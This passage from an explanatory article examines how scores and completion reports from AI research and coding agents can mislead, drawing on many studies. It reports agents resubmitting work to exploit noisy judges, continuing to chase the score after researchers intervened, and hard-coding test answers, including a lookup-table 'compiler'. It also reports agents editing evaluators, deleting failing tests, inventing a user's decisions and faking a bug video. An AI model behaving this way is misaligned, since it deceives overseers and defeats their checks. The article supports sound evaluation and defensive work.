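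Thresholds are also useful for deciding when to stop. *Regimes* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop that began one run with a score of 0.88, which left little room for progress, and promoted five changes in a row. The middle ones were real improvements, but the last two were no better than chance, and the final version scored only 0.01 above the start. The loop had no rule for detecting when its gains had fallen to the level of the noise. The paper suggests adding one but has not tested it.

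### When one test set judges every attempt

Rerunning the highest-scoring program shows whether a lucky run raised its score, but not whether the test questions happen to suit it, because the same questions will suit it just as well the second time.

Hu and Tang measured how large this error becomes. They had openly available Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions, which stayed the same every round. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 16 questions in the loop, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.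 This drop is roughly as expected, since using 16 times as many questions cuts the noise to a quarter.

The error can account for the entire reported gain. When a newer Qwen model started from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 questions reported improvements of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On the 600 questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

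Hu and Tang then tried stricter rules for keeping a change, including a significance test and a rule that the winner must also succeed on a second set of questions. None beat the simple rule over whole runs, and the significance test lost 7 and 12 points of real improvement in two settings. One possible reason is that a version chosen partly for its luck has an inflated score, and the need to beat that score already acts as a hidden threshold for later versions. These experiments covered instructions, not code, and Hu and Tang don't claim that the results extend to agents. The results still suggest using a threshold to avoid false claims rather than to produce a better program.

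Hu and Tang got a more useful measurement at the end by scoring the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself, removed the average bias from the reported gain, and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, and measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

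Sometimes there isn't enough data to set any aside, or the person wants a trustworthy score while the loop is still running. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine learning competitions. On Kaggle, entrants submit predictions many times, and each time a public leaderboard shows their score on one part of the test data. Blum and Hardt showed how an entrant could raise this score without learning anything about the task. On yes-or-no questions, the entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that got more than half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After *k* submissions on *n* questions, the leaderboard score beats guessing by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), even though the method does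 no better than guessing on new questions.

The Ladder is a rule for deciding what to show the entrant:

1. Compute the score of the new submission privately.
2. If it beats the best score shown so far by more than a fixed margin, show the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are, so the entrant learns very little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), even against an entrant who designs every submission to exploit the earlier scores. The majority-vote attack gains only about √(log *k*/*n*). If we ignore constant factors, that gain is 0.04 for *k* = 700 submissions and *n* = 4,000 questions, compared with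 0.42 on an ordinary leaderboard.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the rule that calculates it. The margin is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, computed question by question. This is a lenient significance test, since about 15% of useless submissions would clear it if each were independent of the test data. In exchange, the rule does little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed.

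A keep-if-improved loop with a margin is already close to the Ladder. The main difference is that an agent like Karpathy's also sees the exact score of every attempt it discards. An evaluator that followed the Ladder would hide those scores, so the agent would lose some useful information about near misses. The Ladder also has two limits that matter for agents. First, a competition entry is a fixed list of answers, whereas an agent that resubmits the same training code gets a newly trained model each time. The Ladder can make the score accurate for the model from a lucky run, but it can't show that the code would produce another as good. Second, the protection weakens if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so someone who runs nine agents should have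 them share one Ladder.

### Agents that resubmit their work for luck

The luck described so far was accidental, but agents sought it out in two of the three automated research runs that the AI safety organization Arcadia Impact described in August 2026.

Each run used four to six Claude agents, which submitted findings as *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared code base). An evaluator scored every submission, a leaderboard ranked them, and the agents could read one another's work. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Arcadia's team describes the scoring data as held out, but the agents received a score for every submission. In the strict sense, a *held-out test* uses data that the agent has neither seen nor received scores from.

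In one run, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting its opinions. Another language model scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the agents had changed little except the wording and the order of sentences. They had found that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text to try to get a higher score. If the noise is roughly normal, the best of ten scores for an unchanged text will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the text's mean score.

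The researchers noticed this and told the agents to go back to doing good research, but the original instruction to maximize the score still stood, and the agents gave it priority. The researchers later repeated the run with a different Claude model, more time and no intervention, and the agents behaved in much the same way. One agent started collecting real data after a restart cleared its memory of the earlier work, but it went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard.

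Arcadia's team thinks its prompt may have encouraged this. In it, the team fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for only one side of the argument, which may have suggested to the agents that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

The agents also resubmitted near-identical work on a more conventional task, teaching a model groups of made-up concepts. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. The team then used "check-ins", copying an agent's conversation partway through the run and asking the copy what it was trying to do. One agent had decided that the metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row. The team considers this minor cheating that did not spoil the run, but nobody could have detected it from the rising score alone.

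In the run that the team judged by far the most successful, the metric stopped working. The agents had to train a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, into a model so that it would survive later training. Their scores reached the maximum almost immediately, so they invented harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make the backdoor last. A repeat run went much the same way. The team's explanation is that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they had no score to chase.

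That may be right, but these are case studies without controls, and the tasks differed in other ways. For example, it is easier to invent a good test for a backdoor than for a blog post. The saturated metric also didn't help the researchers check the agents' work, and they found the agents' own descriptions of it harder to understand as the run went on.

Telling an agent that only new data counts doesn't reliably prevent this behaviour. One programmer had Claude Fable write an algorithm that redraws images as polygons, and told it in the instructions that the true goal was performance on a hidden test set. Its last 13 submissions were still versions of one algorithm with different random seeds.

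### Testing the gain on new data

A gain that appears in every rerun can still disappear on new data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the study that produced the Quran-recitation program, gives the clearest example. The program receives an imperfect transcript of a recording. It must identify the verses and divide the transcript between them, or reject the transcript if it isn't recitation. The score is the sum of the errors on these three jobs, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each had three runs from the same blank file, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The evaluator scored every attempt on the same 258 recordings.

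On the visible score, where lower is better, Claude Code's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's averaged 0.007, making Codex about 11 times better. Both agents had found the same general method, but Codex's programs each contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. A few of these may have had a legitimate use, since the count covers every verse number in the code. One of Codex's programs looked up a particular garbled transcript and returned the stored answer. Codex could do this because the evaluator printed the correct verse whenever a program got one wrong. When Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, Codex's lead was much smaller, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude Code's 0.062 to 0.088. Codex gained the rest of its lead later, largely by turning the remaining failures into special cases.

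Nothing in the instructions forbade this, and running the programs again would not have revealed it, since a stored answer is right every time.

The researchers then repeated the study with 151 recordings for the agents to work on and 107 in a held-out test. This time Codex's final programs contained no stored verse numbers.

| Average score (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
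| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, held-out recordings, without the rejection part | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Which agent did better now depends on the measure. Codex was better at finding and dividing verses, although the researchers had predicted that its work would transfer badly. Its overall average is worse because one of its three programs accepted a recording that was not recitation. The held-out test contained only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the program's score. Two recordings are far too few to show which agent is better at rejecting such recordings, and three runs per agent are also few.

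It is also unclear what stopped the memorizing, because the researchers changed four things at once. They added the held-out test, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, and isolated each run so that agents couldn't read one another's files. The paper's conclusion says that memorization "vanishes with one paragraph of disclosure", but its earlier discussion more carefully credits the four changes together. Removing the answers probably explains much of the effect, since it left Codex with nothing to copy.

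Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) is a larger test of whether gains carry over. In the study, a team of agents tried to help a strong model learn from a weaker one, and the score was the fraction of the performance gap recovered. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80% after training on correct labels, a strong model that gets 79.4% right after learning from the weak one has recovered 0.97 of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23 on data about which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

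The 0.97 comes from test data that the agents could submit predictions on as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this made it in effect a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated this. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. A Ladder with a wide enough margin might have done better, because it would have hidden the effect of changing a single answer.

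Wen and colleagues therefore tested the agents' two best methods on data from other subjects, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. So most of the best method's gain carried over to mathematics and about half to coding, and no one could have predicted from the chat score alone that the two methods would differ so much.

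The gain did not carry over to a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, within the noise floor. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. It was also a single attempt with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, and Wen and colleagues suspect a better way of reading them might have worked.

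Testing on new data is a weaker check when the new data shares accidental patterns with the old. Wen and colleagues built a second test set for each subject from different or harder problems, to catch methods that worked only on familiar ones. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On coding, an agent learned to group solutions by the model that wrote them and judge each group as a whole. Methods that relied on such patterns also scored well on the harder problems, because those problems had the same patterns.

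## Keeping the measurement out of the agent's hands

Rerunning a program or scoring it on new data helps only if the evaluator works as intended and the person sees the number it produced. An agent that can edit files and run commands may be able to change both the evaluator and the number. Before interpreting a reported score, a person should therefore ask who chose the data, who ran the evaluator, and who wrote down the result.

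| Who chose the data | Who ran the evaluator | Who wrote down the result | What a person can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person | The score, allowing for noise and selection |
| Person | Person | Agent | The evaluator's own log, which shows whether the agent copied the score correctly |
| Person | Agent | Agent | Only the data, so someone has to run the evaluator again |
| Agent | Agent | Agent | Nothing yet, so someone has to choose new data and run the evaluator on it |

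"Person" here includes a program that the agent cannot alter. A simple keep-if-improved loop on one computer usually belongs in the third row, because the agent starts the evaluator itself and keeps its own log. Even the third column matters, since agents can misreport their results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although checks confirmed none of them.

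*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case that belongs in the bottom row. An agent reported that a classroom exercise in planning an ideal city could detect misconceptions about urban geography, with a score of about 0.71, where guessing scores 0.5. It had computed the score on data from its own simulation, in which it had set the strength of the key relationship by hand. The agent admitted in its own review that the simulation could never prove the idea wrong, but in its headline it still presented the score as evidence that the exercise would be useful in real classrooms. The agent hid nothing, and rerunning its code would presumably give about 0.71 again.

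### When agents can edit the evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) measures how often agents tamper with an evaluator they can edit. The benchmark's three machine learning tasks are classifying credit risks, recognizing objects in small photographs, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. For each run, the agent gets a fresh folder with the data, a training script and an evaluation script. The instructions are to improve the score and don't suggest tampering.

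The benchmark then compares the reported score with a trusted score. The reported score comes from the evaluation script, including any changes the agent has made to it. The trusted score comes from reference code, which in the locked version of the benchmark is a clean copy outside the agent's folder.

In about half of the ordinary runs, the agent changed how the evaluation script computed or reported the score. These attempts succeeded when the agent could edit the evaluator, and the reported scores tended to be higher than the trusted ones. None succeeded when Atinafu and Cohen locked the evaluator.

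That zero is weak evidence of how the agents behaved, because a locked run discards the agent's version of the score and reports the trusted one. Editing the script cannot change the result, so locking has the advantage of working even if nobody predicts or detects the tampering.

The study is small, and the 50% is a weak estimate of how often agents tamper. The two language models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion, both far weaker than the agents people now use for real work. Atinafu and Cohen also split the runs evenly between two agent designs, and the rate was 50% for both language models. Agents of one design may therefore have edited the evaluator almost every time and those of the other almost never, but the paper's text doesn't report the rate for each design. The study also counts any edit to the evaluation script as a tampering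 attempt, whatever the reason.

In a separate test, Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that tried both to alter the evaluator and to use the test data during training. When they protected only one of the two, the attacks on the other succeeded every time. Anyone who locks the evaluator should therefore protect the test data too, even though the ordinary agents in this study made no recorded attempt to read it.

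A difference between the reported and trusted scores does not prove tampering. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two scores still differed in 11 of 240 runs with an open evaluator. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by roughly 25 to 31%. In the control runs, full protection added only about 2%, and Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to ordinary agents triggering more evaluations. If Karpathy's loop took 25 to 31% longer, it would complete 76 to 80 experiments in a night instead of 100. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, since the loop runs the evaluator only once per experiment.

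### Evidence from stronger models

*Reward hacking* means raising a score in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 or 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up code. The models' reward hacking rates ranged from zero to 13.9%.

In Thaman's standard set-up, agents could read the grading scripts and related files, as is common practice. In a hardened version, Thaman gave agents access to fewer files, protected the grading files, checked each step and set strict rules for the output format. Reward hacking fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

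This is better evidence about behavior than the zero in *RewardHackingAgents*, because Thaman identified reward hacking from records of what the agents did and judged their answers separately. Some of the fall must still come from removing opportunities to cheat, so it doesn't show that the agents became more honest. On harder versions of the tasks, the rate rose for all 13 models, including two Claude models that had scored zero on the standard versions. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve. Rogero (2026) likewise concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that making tests harder to exploit helps but that preventing every form of cheating is usually not feasible.

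The type of task also seems to matter. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrowly specified ones. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI security evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

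### Protective steps and their costs

The easiest step is to make the evaluator and its data read-only. Karpathy's repository already separates the file the agent may change from the one it may not, but whoever runs such a loop should check that the computer enforces this rule, rather than relying on the agent to follow an instruction. *MELD* (2026), a system in which several research agents work together, also restores its protected scoring files before each validation. The main drawback of a read-only evaluator is that the agent has to wait for a person to fix any bugs in it.

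Scoring on a separate machine gives stronger protection. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology, kept the scorer and the hidden test data in an environment the agent could not reach. It also stopped all of the agent's processes before scoring, so they could not keep changing the model after the agent's time ran out.

A separate machine still has to run the agent's program to score it, and that program could interfere with the measurement. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates running the program from judging its output. For the invoice program described earlier, one machine would receive the 1,000 invoices, run the program and return 1,000 amounts. A grader elsewhere would hold the correct amounts and compare them with the returned ones. Even if the program took control of the first machine, it could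 not mark itself as passing, because the grader would check only the amounts.

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two existing sets of programming tasks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of attempts, and the agents solving the tasks took almost exactly as long as before. But 22 of the 202 tasks could not be converted, mostly because they needed something like a running service or set a speed target. For speed scores, including the one Lütke improved on Shopify's template engine, a person would have to use another check, such as timing the code independently.

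The conversions also needed careful review. A second agent found problems in 173 of the 180 that succeeded, including security problems in 67, and two errors still got through. Houlamy and colleagues say a careful human reader would have noticed both.

*Fingerprints* can show whether anyone has changed the data or code. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly produces a different string. The person records the fingerprints of the evaluator and data before the run and compares them afterwards. *ReproBAIT* applies the same check to the agent's submission, to confirm that the files did not change during scoring. This takes little computing, but the person has to keep the original fingerprints where the agent can't edit them. Fingerprints reveal a change without preventing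 it, and as *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) notes, they "do not certify correct test design".

Someone else can also recompute the score, using the submitted code and a clean copy of the evaluator and data. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) did this for 12 papers written by each of five automated research systems. It allowed for noise by running each evaluator five times and accepting differences of up to 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger.

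| System | Papers whose main score matched |
|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 |

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne themselves, so its perfect result deserves some caution. The reasons for the 18 mismatches are more useful than the ranking, because few of them look like tampering. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, the system reported a score from a different version of the program than the one it submitted. In one, the submitted program scored 22.79 and the paper reported 25.39. AutoResearchClaw's failures came from missing files, a different version of the evaluator, and random variation. There is therefore good reason to recompute the score even when no one suspects the agent of tampering.

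For a keep-if-improved loop, recomputing the score of only the final version takes one more run. In Karpathy's case, that is five minutes added to a night of experiments. Someone with time for only one check should probably choose this one, because it can catch tampering, copying mistakes and a score taken from the wrong version, and nobody has to know in advance which to look for. It will not expose a program that has stored the visible answers unless the person also uses new data.

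The last step is to keep runs from sharing files, memory or running processes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games in which reward hacking could be detected automatically. An agent that kept its memory from one game to the next tended to continue reward hacking once it had started. Instructions to follow the rules reduced the behavior but did not end it.

Separating runs prevents agents from building on earlier work. Wen and colleagues deliberately let their nine research agents share findings and code, and a keep-if-improved loop depends on each experiment starting from the best version so far. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep its own code and notes but start the evaluator from a clean copy every time. *MELD* does this for its game-playing tasks by rebuilding the scoring folder for each evaluation.

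### What protecting the score cannot fix

All these steps make it more likely that the score is what the metric gives for this work, but they don't improve the metric. In Amazon's book-recommendation study, for example, the agent could not edit the evaluator, but weighted coherence still rewarded clusters containing only one book.

Houlamy and colleagues tested this limit by asking agents to pass the converted tasks without solving them. Of 307 completed attempts, 64 passed. None did so by exploiting a flaw in the protective framework, but 47 passed because the original tests were too weak. At least 34 of the 180 tasks had tests that accepted work that did not solve the problem, and moving the tests to a safer place did not fix this.

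In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and calculated the scores on a remote server, but the agents still took shortcuts in mathematics and coding. Anthropic disqualified the entries that used these shortcuts. It recommends using evaluations that agents can't tamper with and having people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

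## Judging coding agents by passing tests and completion reports

In everyday programming, the evaluator is usually a set of automated tests, and the score is the share that pass. An automated test is a short program that runs part of the software on a fixed input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expected. For the invoice program described earlier, one test might enter an invoice for $900 and check that $900 appears in the accounts. A coding agent typically runs the tests itself, uses the failures to decide what to fix, and finishes with a completion report, in which it summarizes its changes and states that the tests pass.

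A passing test shows that the software gave the expected result on that input, on that machine. How much more a person can conclude depends on the tests, and good enough tests can largely replace reading the code. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a chip company, Centaur, that had about as many test engineers as designers and ran tests, most of them newly generated, on about 1,000 machines at all times. Its engineers didn't review code by default, and it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

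Few software teams have such tests, but many now rely just as heavily on passing tests, for the same reason that people read only the score of an overnight loop. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight "collapses onto a single surface", the test suite.

A coding agent can pass its tests and report that it has finished even when the tests miss part of the task, the code works but is too hard to maintain, or the report doesn't match what the agent did.

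### Test-passing code that maintainers would turn down

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the original developers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed every test. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, checking for five kinds of failure.

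| Kind of failure | 4 pull requests that passed the tests | 11 that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

None of the 15 was ready to merge. METR estimated that the four that passed needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task. Apart from the first row, the two columns are similar, so whether a pull request passed was a poor guide to the rest of the work. But four pull requests is a small sample, both projects have strict standards, and the model is now old. The study is now most useful as a list of what tests tend to leave out.

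METR's larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent. One set fails on the original code and passes once someone fixes the problem. The other passes before and after the fix, which confirms that nothing else broke.

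METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Judging by METR's counts for each model, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good work was failing the tests, and found that it rarely did. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the pull requests that passed.

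That figure includes a correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one, an acceptance rate of 34% means that half of the changes were good.

Applied to METR's published figures, the correction lowers the rejection rate for work that passed from about 63% to 45%. Five models each attempted 95 problems, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed. The maintainers' uncorrected acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower, or about 21% of attempts, so they accepted about 37% of the work that passed. Dividing 37% by 0.68 gives a corrected acceptance rate of about 55%. The 68% is based on only 47 human-written changes and could easily be off by 13 points in either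 direction, which would put the corrected rejection rate anywhere from about 32% to 54%.

Some changes were rejected for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others were rejected because they broke other code or did not solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so current models may well do better.

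The agents also had no chance to revise their code, whereas human developers usually receive comments and submit a better version. For this reason, METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. A reviewer can send an agent's code back with comments too, so the result is mainly a warning against merging code that passes tests but that nobody has read.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

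One reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was that many tests rejected correct work. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that nobody asked for. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flaws it found affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%.

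The second reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix for at least one problem, in some cases word for word. A pass on such a problem may show only that the model remembered the answer.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the most common problem human reviewers found, in 9.4% of the tasks, was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

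Few companies examine their own tests this carefully, so a reviewer should expect some tests to check too little and accept bad work, and others to reject correct work. The second error causes a less obvious problem if the reviewer requires every test to pass, because the agent may then be able to finish only by fitting its code to the tests.

### Code fitted to the visible tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, measured how often coding agents write code that handles particular test cases specially instead of solving the problem. They gave three agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a folder that contained most of the tests and could edit any file in it. In nine of the problems, the tests contradicted the problem description or rejected some correct answers. The figures below give the rate for each agent and come from the May 2026 version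 of the paper.

| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22% |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the difference between the columns is large for all three, which suggests that a team can reduce this behavior by correcting its tests.

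On 20.7% of the sound problems, Claude Code also submitted a program that solved only part of the problem, such as one that handles small cases correctly and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristic solutions and don't count them as reward hacking, since they could be honest best efforts. Most of them failed the visible tests, but three passed every test, including the held-out ones.

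An AI judge that read the code did better than the held-out tests. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as Gabor and colleagues know, missed nothing. But they had only 12 confirmed cases to test the judges on, and contest programs are much shorter and easier to read than most commercial software.

It is unclear whether newer models do this less. Gabor and colleagues found that the rate fell among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, though they note that the behavior may have moved to harder problems. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found more reward hacking in newer models when it reran public benchmarks under stricter conditions. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate, for example, fell from 91% to 82%. Cursor was partly concerned that agents could access known fixes, which is different from writing special cases for tests.

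SpecBench covers much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. In a database, for example, the visible tests check separately that a program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

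gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

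The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A loop that keeps a new version whenever that score improves would have done the same.

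Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, which seems too broad. They report that the agent did not cheat in the database case, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs. Still, a reviewer who sees only the visible tests cannot tell whether the agent cheated, made a mistake or did good work.

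Giving the agent more tests only sometimes helped. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

Even a large, respected test suite can leave out an entire requirement of the task. Claude Opus 4.6, working under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the extra failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it could not have revealed this problem.

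### Completion reports that do not match the work

A completion report can also be wrong about work that the tests don't cover, or about the tests themselves. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for analysing AI agents, studied about 8,600 real coding sessions. One behavior it looked for was *overselling success*, or giving the user a better impression of the work than the transcript supports.

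Transluce had a language model, Claude Opus 5, read each transcript and apply a written procedure. The judge collected the agent's claims about what it had done or checked, then compared them with the command outputs, error messages and the agent's recorded reasoning. A claim counted as overselling if this evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it never checked. If the agent plainly admitted an omission, for example by writing "I did not run the tests", that point did not count as overselling.

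The judge called a case severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live under a false assurance. In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. During the procedure's development, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, challenged every severe verdict, and Transluce's researchers reviewed the disagreements.

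The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. The often-quoted "around 2%" applies only to the public sessions, and the rate for both groups together is about 1.1%. It is unclear why the rates differ so much, because the developers, tasks and models may all have differed between the two groups.

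In another of the study's examples, an agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It could not convert one test, so it deleted that test and reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. In its recorded reasoning, it mentioned that it had removed a failing test. Deleting a failing test can make the score misleading as well as the report. If 199 of 200 tests pass and an agent deletes the one that fails, the pass rate rises from 99.5% to 100%.

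Less serious misreporting is much more common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, some of them from the same public dataset, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent did. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes, or about 18 episodes per 100 sessions, although some sessions had several. Over time, the rate of episodes fell, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The count leaves out every false report that the developer believed, and those matter most to someone who reads only the report.

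Luu's experience shows how convincing false evidence can be. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find which change to a program had caused a user interface bug. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said it had confirmed this with a test. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal browser test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered a video from a different set-up, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu still had doubts, tried to reproduce the bug by hand, and discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. This is one person's account of an older model, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen, but a reviewer who asked for proof and received that video would probably have accepted it.

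### A low rate over many sessions

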